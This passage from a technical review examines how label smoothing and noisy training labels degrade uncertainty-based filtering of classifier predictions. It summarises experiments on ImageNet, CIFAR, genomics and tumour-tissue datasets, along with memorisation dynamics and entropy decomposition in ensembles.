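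Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing doesn't preserve the ranking in practice, although by this reasoning it should, as uniform noise does in the ideal case. They trained networks on ImageNet and on street scenes, changing only α. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the filter kept most predictions, but raised it when the filter withheld more. To reach an error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the filter had to withhold almost all of the smoothed networks' predictions. Smoothing harmed filtering by entropy about as much as filtering by confidence.

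The damage was worse on unfamiliar inputs. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same kinds of object and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. These are the error rates for a ResNet-50 among the accepted predictions:

| Smoothing (α) | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
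| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

The smoothed networks also accepted more sketches, 2,362 at α = 0.3 compared with 1,148 without smoothing.

This may explain why, in the comparison of 523 ImageNet networks, the uncertainty of some very accurate networks was poor at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the training code of several weak performers, including the EfficientNet-V2 family, whose largest member had the lowest AUROC of all. Galil and colleagues had reported that some of their best vision transformers also used label smoothing, which would count against this explanation, but Xia and colleagues found no sign of it in those models' original papers or code.

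Their account of the mechanism starts from the fact that a network doesn't fit all inputs equally well. At each training step, smoothing adds a downward push on the top raw score, compared with ordinary training. The size of the push is

α × (chance that the prediction is right − 1/K)

Suppose two ImageNet predictions have the same confidence at some point in training, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other, which the network fits poorly, has a 30% chance. With α = 0.1, smoothing pushes down their top scores with strengths of 0.095 and 0.030. The push on the better prediction is about three times as strong, so the worse one comes to look relatively more certain. If the network fitted every input perfectly, two predictions with the same confidence would have the same chance of being right, and smoothing would push both down equally.

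The formula describes single training steps, not the finished network, but measurements on test images support it. Among predictions with the same confidence, the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had higher top raw scores when it was wrong than when it was right. The network trained without smoothing showed little difference.

That pattern also allows a repair. Raw scores are known as logits, and logit normalisation divides them by a measure of their overall size:

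normalised top score = z_top / (|z_1|^q + … + |z_K|^q)^(1/q)

The filter then uses this number in place of confidence. Developers first subtract the average raw score and use labelled validation data to choose q, a whole number from 1 to 8 in these experiments. The network needs no retraining, and its predictions stay the same.

Softmax confidence depends on the differences between raw scores, whereas the normalised score depends on their ratios. For example, with 1,000 classes, one input might have leading scores of 10 and 8 and another 12 and 10, with all other scores zero. The softmax gives them confidences of 0.85 and 0.88, but with q = 5 their normalised scores are 0.945 and 0.935, so the second input becomes the less certain one. This is the right correction for a smoothed network, in which high raw scores at a given confidence are a sign of error.

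Logit normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to the unsmoothed ones on ImageNet, though some confident errors remained in the street scenes. As expected, it did little for networks trained without smoothing, since their raw scores held no extra information about errors. Xia and colleagues' proof is weaker than their experiments. It shows that adding the same amount to every raw score lowers the normalised score, but their method subtracts the average, which cancels any such addition. The method must therefore work only through differences in the leading scores, as in the example above, and their measurements do show this effect.

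### Where smoothing and label noise differ

Lukasik and colleagues found that smoothing helps on a noisy dataset, so it does not simply amount to adding more noise. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise. Without smoothing, the network predicted the true class for 39.9% of the mislabelled training images and the wrong recorded label for 17.9%. With smoothing at α = 0.2, the figures were 53.0% and 8.3%. Smoothing also raised accuracy on clean test images, for example from 70.9% to 71.6% on ImageNet.

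Wei and colleagues found that the benefit disappears at high noise rates, where the noisy labels already flatten the probabilities too much. They proposed a negative α instead. With two classes and 20% noise, the ideal α for cancelling the noise is −0.67, which gives a target of 1.33 for the recorded class and −0.33 for the other. No network can output such probabilities, so the loss has no minimum, and Xia and colleagues could not train stably enough to test the method.

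Smoothing can help on noisy data because the equivalence holds only on average. Smoothing gives every example of a class the same mild mixture of labels, while a noisy dataset gives each example one definite label, which may be wrong. During the first pass through the data, each label is in effect a fresh random draw, so the average push on the raw scores is the same as under smoothing, and the ranking may suffer in the same way. On later passes the same wrong labels repeat, and a large network can learn them one by one. Its probabilities then move away from the flattened frequencies and towards certainty about individual labels, including the wrong ones.

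## What happens when a network memorises wrong labels

A network trained with some wrong labels usually learns patterns that many examples share before it memorises the wrong labels. In the early stage, it predicts the true class for most of the mislabelled training examples.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured both phases on MNIST. They added uniform noise to the training labels, trained a small network for 200 epochs (full passes through the data), and tested it on clean labels after each one. These are averages over ten runs:

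| Wrong training labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Test accuracy at epoch 200 | Wrong labels memorised by epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 96% |

With 40% noise, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training digits at epoch 5. It had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 12 and half of them by epoch 20. *Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (2019) reports the same sequence for photographs. Its network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, predicted the true class for 80% of the mislabelled images around epoch 15, before it began to overfit.

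### Why the shared patterns come first

Under the usual training loss, each example pushes up the raw score of its recorded class with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently assigns to that class. The example also pushes down the score of every other class, with a strength equal to that class's current probability.

With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, 100 nearly identical photographs of cats would include about 60 labelled "cat" and about 4.4 with each of the other nine labels. At the start of training, the network assigns each class a probability of 0.1. The total push on the cat score is 60 − 100 × 0.1, or +50, and on each other class it is 4.4 − 10, or −5.6. The network therefore learns to classify all 100 photographs as cats, including the 40 with wrong labels.

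These pushes balance when "cat" reaches 0.60 and every other class 0.044, the flattened probabilities of the ideal case. Each photograph still pushes its recorded class up, with a strength of 0.956 if it is mislabelled and 0.40 if it is correctly labelled. The pushes cancel for features that all 100 photographs share, but not for details found in only one of them. From here on, the network can lower its loss mainly by learning such details. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) gives a similar account for CIFAR-10 with 40% human label errors, in which correct labels dominate the early training steps and mislabelled examples take over later.

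Whether a network fits the clean or the wrong labels first depends on how it is trained. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted the wrong labels before the clean ones on arithmetic tasks, and in a similar order on MNIST. Each training step in those experiments used the whole dataset, whereas most training uses small random batches.

### From a memorised label to a confident error

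*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) calls a label memorised if the network fits it well even though the rest of the data makes it hard to predict. Such a label can cause a confident error on a new input in four steps:

1. The training set contains a clear photograph of a cat with the label "dog". After the first phase, the network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.044. The loss on this example is −ln(0.044), or 3.1, compared with 0.5 for a correctly labelled cat.
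2. Further training lowers that loss by using details peculiar to the photograph, such as the striped sofa behind the cat, until "dog" has a probability of 0.99.
3. A new photograph shows another clear cat on a similar sofa. It shares enough of those details for the network to give "dog" a probability of, say, 0.97.
4. The uncertainty score is 0.03, so the filter accepts the wrong answer.

If training had stopped after the first phase, the network would have answered "cat" with a confidence of about 0.60.

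Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, showed that a network's errors on new inputs can closely follow the wrong labels in its training data. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of all the labels wrong. Once the network had fitted every training label, it called roughly 30% of the cats in the test set objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. A classifier with ideal probabilities, flattened by the label noise to 70% animal and 30% object for a clear cat, would have called every clear cat an animal.

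They proved that the same thing happens with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. This suggests that trained networks are also "local" in some sense. Their experiments recorded only the predicted class, not the confidence, but a simple model shows how locality would affect an uncertainty filter. Suppose every input clearly belongs to one of two classes, and a random 20% of the training labels are wrong. The classifier predicts the most common label among the closest training examples and uses that label's share as its confidence.

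| Training examples that vote | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.85 |

With one vote, the confidence is always 100%, so it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With five votes, an error requires at least three wrong labels among the neighbours. The vote is then usually three to two, so the error has low confidence. With a very large number of votes, the errors disappear and every confidence approaches 80%, which is pure flattening. Memorisation moves a network towards the one-vote case. It damages the order of the scores because some clear inputs get a wrong answer with as much confidence as the right answers around them.

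At the four noise rates, the digit network finished with accuracies of 85.5%, 65.9%, 43.0% and 20.0%, close to the 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% or so that copying a single neighbour's label would give. It was also almost certain about its training examples. At 40% noise, flattened probabilities would have an entropy of 67% of the maximum, but the network's average entropy on the training digits was at most 1.4% of the maximum. This doesn't directly show how confident the network was in its errors on new digits.

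The network's errors on new inputs depend on which training labels happened to be wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* describes this as a lottery in which even a model that is 99% accurate could misclassify anyone.

### Stopping early and training to the end

Early stopping means ending training before the network memorises many wrong labels. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, describe training as a path that first approaches the ideal probabilities for the noisy labels and then moves away from them as the network overfits. The aim of early stopping is to end training when the path is closest to those probabilities.

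Even a network that stops training before it memorises the wrong labels can have the wrong probabilities. Olmin and Lindsten studied noise that spreads evenly over the wrong classes, at a rate that may vary between inputs but stays low enough for the true class to remain the most likely label. They proved that the ideal probabilities for the noisy labels give the same predictions as those for the clean labels, but have higher entropy on average and are not calibrated to the clean labels. In a small example, they flipped 20% of the labels on points arranged in circles and stopped training early. The network's accuracy on clean test data was 98.4%, compared with 99.2% without noise, but it was clearly more uncertain.

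An early-stopped network therefore tends to be underconfident. One example is Khan and Misri's decision encoder, which made only four passes through its data. *ProSelfLC* (2022) tracked confidence and accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 with uniform label noise. Confidence fell furthest below accuracy at about the time the network began to fit the wrong labels, and the gap was larger at 40% noise than at 20%.

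A lower threshold can correct for this under uniform noise. But noise whose rate varies between inputs can also change the order of the scores, so Olmin and Lindsten's guarantee about accuracy doesn't apply to a filter.

Confidence rises again as the network memorises, but the network doesn't always become overconfident on new inputs. In *ProSelfLC*, the final networks were overconfident on mislabelled training images and underconfident on correctly labelled ones, but only slightly miscalibrated on test images. This doesn't show that a filter would work, because good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

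Changing the loss does not reliably prevent memorisation either. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks on MNIST with 30% and 50% label noise. With the usual loss, training accuracy came close to 100% and test accuracy fell. With mean absolute error, which is supposed to resist label noise, test accuracy stayed high. But when they started training with mean absolute error from a network that had already memorised the labels, the results were much closer to those with the usual loss, and the training loss ended lower than it had from a random start. The apparent resistance therefore came from training getting stuck before it could memorise the labels.

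Mean absolute error has another drawback for selective prediction. The ideal network under this loss gives its predicted class a probability of 1 for every input, however ambiguous, so its confidence can't rank predictions.

Developers also have to decide when to stop training. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments, training to the end or until the training loss levelled off gave accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points lower than at the best epoch. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* proposes setting aside some of the noisy data and stopping when accuracy on it starts to fall. This needs no clean labels, but the theoretical support is for uniform noise. The rule is also based only on accuracy, and the epoch with the best accuracy may not be the one with the best separation.

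### Accuracy can hide the damage

*Towards Robust Uncertainty Estimation in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong training labels made several methods of estimating uncertainty much worse. On some datasets the estimates became "completely absurd" even though test accuracy barely changed. Cleaning the data helped only partly.

A few memorised wrong labels could make the filter much less effective while barely changing accuracy. Suppose a network trained on clean labels makes 50 errors on 1,000 inputs, and a filter that withholds the 200 most uncertain predictions catches 45 of them. The error rate among the accepted answers is 5 in 800, or 0.6%. If memorised labels add ten confident errors that pass the filter, that rate triples to 15 in 800, or 1.9%. A developer who checks only accuracy would probably not notice, because it falls only from 95% to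 94%.

*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) reports the largest experiment on uncertainty scores and wrong training labels. It tested how well 20 scores distinguish familiar inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, from unfamiliar ones, such as pictures of house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Its main AUROC is therefore the chance that a score ranks an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one, not the chance that a wrong prediction is more uncertain than a right one.

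The experiment used three types of network and 22 sets of labels: four clean, six with real errors, and twelve with synthetic errors at matching rates. The real errors affected between 9% and 40% of the labels. Each type of network was trained on each set with three random seeds and saved twice, at its best accuracy on clean validation labels and at the end of training, which produced 396 classifiers. All the tests used clean labels.

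Even with 9% wrong labels, the median AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 5 points. The table shows results for plain confidence, using the best network for each set of labels. Clothing1M is a collection of pictures from shopping websites.

| Training images and noise rate | Clean labels | Real errors | Synthetic, class-dependent | Synthetic, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
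| CIFAR-100, 40% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Uniform label errors harmed most scores more than real ones did, although plain confidence on Clothing1M was an exception. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that randomly scattered errors make it hard for a network to learn which images to be uncertain about, so it becomes less confident about all of them. When errors concentrate on certain classes or kinds of image, the network can stay confident about the rest. Early stopping improved almost every score, but early-stopped networks sometimes lost more detection performance for the same drop in accuracy.

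Plain confidence could not distinguish familiar images that the networks had misclassified from unfamiliar images. Its median AUROC was about 0.5, however accurate the network was. Only four of the 20 scores had a median AUROC of at least 0.6, and all four measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data.

This is a failure if the goal is to detect only unfamiliar images, but a filter for wrong predictions should withhold both mistakes and unfamiliar images. The filter works if mistakes look as uncertain as unfamiliar images and correct predictions look more certain than either. The result is therefore mildly encouraging for selective prediction, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't compare wrong predictions with correct ones. The median is also taken across clean and noisy labels and both stopping points, so it could hide confident errors in the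 networks that memorised the most.

### Why human errors can be harder than random ones

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N by collecting three new labels for each CIFAR-10 training image from paid online workers. They compared networks trained on these labels with networks trained on labels with synthetic errors that followed the same transition matrix. Networks trained on clean labels reached 92.9% accuracy.

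| Which human label they used | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with matched synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First of three | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong one, if any of the three was wrong | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Human and synthetic noise confuse trucks with cars equally often, so the difference must come from which trucks are mislabelled. Wei, Zhu and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar images. The pattern of errors differed between groups for human labels but was almost the same for synthetic ones. Human errors occur more often on misleading or ambiguous images. Networks trained on human labels also reached 95% confidence in wrong answers on the training images more readily than those trained on synthetic labels.

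Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, found that networks can learn many of these errors without memorising them. They measured memorisation as the chance that a network predicts an example's recorded label after training on that example, minus the chance when the example is left out. To estimate both chances, they trained 1,500 networks, leaving a random subset of the examples under study out of each network's training data.

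For many wrong human labels, both chances were above 60%. The networks predicted the wrong label even without having seen that example, because similar images had the same wrong label. This was rare with synthetic errors, many of which the networks never learned at all. The human errors that networks learned in this way formed tight clusters, such as a group of deer that annotators had often called horses. (Some of them looked like moose.)

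Early stopping can't prevent errors caused by a cluster of similar images with the same wrong label, because the network learns the cluster as a shared pattern. If 70 of 100 similar deer are labelled "horse", training pushes the raw scores towards "horse" from the beginning, and the opposing pushes balance when its probability reaches 0.70. The network then classifies a new deer of this kind as "horse" with 70% confidence, although a useful filter should report high uncertainty on such images.

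Lim and colleagues then created noise of this kind by relabelling tight clusters of CIFAR-10 images. They compared it with noise near the decision boundary, using ordinary training and several methods designed for noisy labels. At a 35% noise rate, accuracy was 4.5 to 9.0 points lower with the clustered noise than with the boundary noise. At the higher rate they tested, it was 13.9 to 30.1 points lower.

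If annotators split evenly between "deer" and "horse" on ambiguous images, the network can learn to be uncertain about them, and the filter will then withhold its predictions. But if most annotators make the same mistake, the network learns the mistake. This may be why human labelling errors can harm accuracy more than uniformly random ones do, yet harm the detection of unfamiliar images less.

The difference in accuracy was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no reliable difference between noise types at the same noise rate. They stopped training half of their networks early using clean validation labels, which may have reduced the difference.

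*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) tested uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the inputs a model is least sure about. On two of the three datasets, there was no clear difference between the effects of label errors on hard inputs and random label errors at noise rates up to 30%, although errors on hard inputs might be expected to do more harm.

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten training methods designed for noisy labels on seven medical image datasets, and found that performance fell substantially under heavy noise and real errors. They also created synthetic errors by using a trained network's probabilities to choose a plausible wrong class for each image. But they drew each image's chance of being mislabelled at random, so a clear image was as likely to get a wrong label as a blurry one. This noise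 imitates the kinds of mistake that annotators make, but not their tendency to make more mistakes on ambiguous images, so a filter that works well under it could still fail with real annotators.

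## How label noise enters estimates of model uncertainty

Wrong training labels raise a network's data uncertainty, much as ambiguous inputs do, but in principle they should not affect its model uncertainty. A filter based on model uncertainty should therefore be unaffected by label noise if its score measures model uncertainty separately from data uncertainty. The usual score does this only imperfectly.

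### Splitting the entropy

The standard method needs several predictions for the same input, either from the members of an ensemble or from repeated passes with dropout. It splits the entropy of their average into two parts:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement is formally called mutual information, and in practice people compute it by subtracting the members' average entropy from the total entropy. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why this average represents data uncertainty. Choosing one member removes all doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must come from the data. Since nobody knows which member is right, the method averages that entropy over all of them.

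Here are three pictures that two ensemble members have to sort into cats and dogs:

| Picture | "Cat" according to member 1 | "Cat" according to member 2 | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Blurred | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar breed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The blurred picture and the unfamiliar breed have the same total entropy. For the blurred picture, all of it is data uncertainty, while for the unfamiliar breed, just over half is disagreement. This distinction is useful in practice because a person may recognise the unfamiliar breed, whereas the blurred picture calls for a new photograph (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*).

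Filtering out wrong predictions is a different task, and disagreement alone does it poorly. The prediction for the blurred picture is wrong half the time, but its disagreement is zero, so the filter would accept it. A filter that leaves out data uncertainty ignores real ambiguity as well as label noise.

### Why noise changes the disagreement

With unlimited data, every member would learn the same flattened probabilities. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, both members would give the clear picture a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.95. The average entropy would rise from 0.29 to 0.78 bits, and the disagreement would stay at zero. This is the theoretical reason to expect noise to affect only the average entropy.

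With limited data, memorisation can increase disagreement between ensemble members. Members of an ordinary ensemble train on the same wrong labels but start from different random weights, so they may fit a wrong label in different ways. Suppose a photo of a cat is mislabelled "dog", and one member memorises the label using the sofa in the background while another uses the lamp. Given a new photo of a cat on a similar sofa without a lamp, the first member predicts "dog" and the second predicts "cat". If each is 99% confident, the disagreement is 0.92 bits, even though the photo is clear. Members that stop training early, or train on different subsets of the data, may also have memorised different wrong labels.

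Flattening has the opposite effect. For the unfamiliar breed, 20% noise turns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.74 and 0.26. The average entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 and the disagreement falls from 0.53 to 0.17, even though the members' estimates of the true class differ as much as before.

Total entropy also has a maximum, so a high average entropy leaves little room for disagreement. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, even the clearest prediction, once flattened by the noise, has an entropy of 2.24 bits out of a possible 3.32, so the disagreement can be at most 1.08 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question for reasons like this whether the two parts should add up to the total. De Jong's team shows the problem on artificial points from two classes that overlap more and more towards the right.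 A dropout network had high disagreement beyond the left edge of the training data but not beyond the right edge, even though it had just as little data there.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is model uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that ensemble members differ only through the randomness of training, so their disagreement misses the uncertainty from having drawn one dataset and not another. In its experiments, training randomness still appeared to be the larger source of uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), however, proves that the members agree more than they should when the training objective fully determines the network. When it doesn't, their disagreement reflects the random starting weights, on a scale that depends on a training setting. Real ensembles lie somewhere between these cases. Wrong labels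 change the course of training, so they could also change the disagreement in this way.

### Measuring the effect

De Jong's team trained classifiers on four datasets with 0% to 100% of the training labels randomly swapped, in steps of 10%. The inputs stayed the same, so model uncertainty should have stayed roughly constant. The team recorded the error rate and the average of each uncertainty score at each noise level, then computed the correlation between the error rate and each average across noise levels. The correlation should be near 1 for a score of data uncertainty and near 0 for a score of model uncertainty.

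The average entropy did well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 when averaged over the datasets. These are the correlations for the disagreement:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Clothing images | Wine chemistry | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.87 | 0.95 |
| DropConnect | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Flipout | 0.48 | −0.60 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

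DropConnect switches off single connections instead of whole units. Flipout is a way of training variational networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight and draw new weights for each pass. Both signs occur, as expected if noise can push the disagreement either way. An alternative to the entropy split has the network predict a variance for each raw score. It did worse, and its measure of model uncertainty had a correlation above 0.7 with the error rate in every combination of method and dataset.

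These correlations don't measure the size of a change. A tiny but steady rise has a correlation near 1, and a large rise followed by an equal fall can have one near 0. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement stayed fairly level until nearly all the labels were random, and then fell. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a more informative measure in its label-noise tests, the percentage rise in model uncertainty for each 1% rise in data uncertainty. It treats values above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

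The best result for the disagreement comes from ImageNet, where its correlation with the error rate was only 0.015 in an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch. This was a single run with four noise levels, so the disagreement could have risen and fallen across them and still produced a correlation near zero. The result also depended on the formula for disagreement. When de Jong and colleagues used the variance between members instead, the correlation for the same ensemble was 0.64.

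The problem was much worse with pretrained networks. De Jong's team took three copies of a network trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10. The copies disagreed very little, and their disagreement had a correlation above 0.9 with the label noise, compared with 0.31 for the ensemble trained from scratch. Many practical classifiers start from pretrained networks, so the higher figure may be more relevant.

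These results are all averages over a test set, but a filter depends on how individual inputs rank. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) examined this ranking in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, without adding label noise. They applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet and found that the rank correlation across images between the two parts, disagreement and data uncertainty, was 0.78 to 0.99. A filter on disagreement would therefore withhold largely the same images as a filter on data uncertainty.

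De Jong's team objects that such a correlation doesn't prove the split has failed, because the true uncertainties may themselves be correlated. For example, an ambiguous kind of image may also be rare. Mucsányi's team had found this on ImageNet, but estimated that it accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. That estimate is only a rough guide, because it comes from a different way of splitting the uncertainty. De Jong's team also suspects that pretraining contributed to the correlation, since the ImageNet networks in the comparison were pretrained.

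Mucsányi's team found that one score, the Mahalanobis score, was unrelated to data uncertainty. It measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and it had no correlation with how much human annotators disagreed about an image. It was the best at detecting mildly corrupted images, for which the team had specifically tuned it, but on ordinary test images it was the worst of all 18 methods at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. Most of the others had an AUROC within 0.014 of plain confidence. Evidential networks did better, but with lower accuracy. The Mahalanobis score was the closest to pure model uncertainty, and it filtered errors poorly because many errors on ordinary images come from ambiguity.

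### Noise in two classes out of six

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, added label noise to only part of the data, which makes it possible to see which predictions become more uncertain. They generated DNA sequences, each containing a short pattern that one of six proteins binds to, and trained networks to identify the protein. For two of the proteins, JUN and MEF2A, they swapped 15%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the training and validation sets, but left the test labels unchanged.

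The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted probability across ensemble members or passes, which is another measure of disagreement. Saran's team reports its changes on a logarithmic scale. The table converts them to multiples of the score without noise, averaged over five runs:

| Labels swapped | Method | Accuracy | Increase for the two swapped classes | Increase for the four others |
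|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Dropout | 95% | 52 times | 3.7 times |
| 15% | Variational | 91% | 45 times | 3.5 times |
| 15% | Ensemble of ten | 95% | 20 times | 4.9 times |
| 30% | Dropout | 93% | 45 times | 3.2 times |
| 30% | Variational | 87% | 79 times | 8.6 times |
| 30% | Ensemble of ten | 94% | 28 times | 9.2 times |
| 50% | Dropout | 79% | 74 times | 3.2 times |
| 50% | Variational | 76% | 91 times | 9.2 times |
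| 50% | Ensemble of ten | 78% | 28 times | 12 times |

The multiples are so large partly because the scores were tiny to begin with, but the theory doesn't predict the steep rise in both disagreement and mutual information. With half the labels swapped, every member should ideally predict an even split between JUN and MEF2A for a JUN sequence, so the average entropy would be high and the disagreement zero. Saran's team takes the rise as a sign that the networks were fitting individual wrong labels.

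The four other classes had no wrong labels, but their scores also rose. Saran's team attributes this to the layers that all six classes share, since wrong labels for two classes change the features that the network uses for every class. In the table, dropout spreads the noise least, but this result is less certain because it depends on which test sequences the score covers. The table uses each class's probability on all test sequences, and the order of the methods changes when the score covers only the sequences that a network assigns to the class.

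The 15% noise rate is the most troubling for a filter. Accuracy was almost as high as with clean labels, because most labels for each protein were still right, but uncertainty about JUN and MEF2A had already risen about as much as it did at 50%. A single threshold for all six classes would tend to withhold many correct predictions about these two proteins before it withheld wrong ones about the others. Setting a threshold for each class would help. Saran's team didn't measure the AUROC in this experiment, so it is unknown how much worse the filter became.

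Noise also made the methods agree less about which sequences were uncertain. With clean labels, any two methods shared 71 to 80 of their 100 most uncertain sequences for each protein. With half the labels swapped, they shared 42 to 58 for JUN and MEF2A.

The study's one test of filtering used real data on 27 proteins, with noisy labels and very unequal class sizes. Keeping the 65% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty raised average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks the true binding sites, from 0.20 to 0.22. The gain is small, and its size can't be traced to any one problem in the data.

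The entropy split comes closer to the theory in Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues' *Arctique* (2024), a collection of synthetic images of colon tissue. Networks learned to mark the cells in each image from labels with switched cell types, distorted outlines or missing cells. Uncertainty rose with the noise, and most of it was in the data part. This is compatible with the genomics result, since disagreement can grow many times over and still be the smaller part. However, total uncertainty missed some errors. Where labels for isolated cells were missing, the networks failed to mark the cells but were uncertain there. In crowded areas they wrongly merged neighbouring cells, and the uncertainty maps did not flag these errors.

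### Ensembles, dropout and variational networks on tumour tissue

An ensemble may still be worth training for its averaged prediction, even if disagreement among its members is unreliable under label noise. *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2022) compared the main methods for estimating uncertainty on 50 slides of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients at five Dutch clinics. The researchers cut the slides into small square tiles and trained networks to predict whether each tile contained tumour. One method, test-time augmentation, averages a single network's predictions over rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of a tile.

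Normally the team left out tumour tiles with less than 25% of their area inside the annotated tumour, because annotators often disagree about the border. For the noise tests it put these tiles back and made two corrupted versions of the training set. In one, every tile had a 25% chance of getting the wrong label. In the other, only tumour tiles on the border did, and they became "healthy". The test set stayed as it was. Each cell below gives accuracy, then balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on tumour tiles and the accuracy on healthy ones:

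| Method | No flips | Uniform flips | Border flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96.1% / 83.2% | 95.6% / 83.8% | 96.8% / 78.8% |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% / 83.0% | 95.6% / 83.3% | 97.4% / 78.8% |
| Dropout | 96.3% / 80.6% | 95.6% / 80.7% | 97.1% / 77.9% |
| Dropout ensemble | 96.8% / 82.2% | 95.6% / 79.3% | 97.5% / 76.6% |
| Variational | 96.0% / 82.4% | 93.0% / 80.1% | 97.2% / 79.2% |
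| Variational ensemble | 96.4% / 83.1% | 93.2% / 80.2% | 97.4% / 80.0% |
| Test-time augmentation | 96.4% / 86.0% | 94.8% / 82.9% | 97.2% / 80.5% |
| Augmentation ensemble | 96.5% / 86.0% | 95.0% / 83.6% | 97.5% / 81.1% |

Ensembles were 0.2 to 0.6 points more accurate than single networks under border flips. Under uniform flips the gain was at most 0.2 points, and plain and dropout networks gained nothing from ensembling. In the detailed figures, ensembling did not improve the plain network's balanced accuracy under either kind of flip and lowered the dropout network's, although Mehrtens and colleagues describe ensembles as consistently better on this measure too. Dropout alone had a lower balanced accuracy than the single network throughout. The variational network was 2.6 points less accurate than the single network under uniform flips but slightly more accurate under border flips.

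Border flips change labels only from "tumour" to "healthy", so the networks raised fewer false alarms but missed more tumour. Because most tiles are healthy, this increased accuracy but reduced balanced accuracy. Putting the border tiles back had already lowered the single network's accuracy by 1.5 points, from 97.6% to 96.1%. Flipping a quarter of all labels at random lowered it by only another half a point.

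The uniform flips damaged calibration far more, raising the calibration error of all eight methods from between 0.04 and 0.06 to between 0.26 and 0.28. Flattening explains most of this increase. With two classes and 25% of labels wrong, the ideal confidence can't exceed 0.75, so a network that is right 95.6% of the time is underconfident by at least 0.2. Ensembling can't fix this, because the average of several flattened predictions is just as flat. But flattening by itself preserves the ranking, so a calibration error of 0.27 doesn't show that a filter would fail.

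In a separate experiment without added label flips, Mehrtens's team measured how well the methods filter errors on slides from familiar and unfamiliar clinics. Withholding uncertain tiles raised accuracy for nearly every method, usually most steeply over the first 20% of tiles withheld, but no method was best everywhere. These results are evidence about filtering when the clinic and scanner change. For label noise, the main results are accuracy and calibration, so the finding that ensembles resist noise better does not show that their uncertainty is better at ranking errors when labels are noisy.

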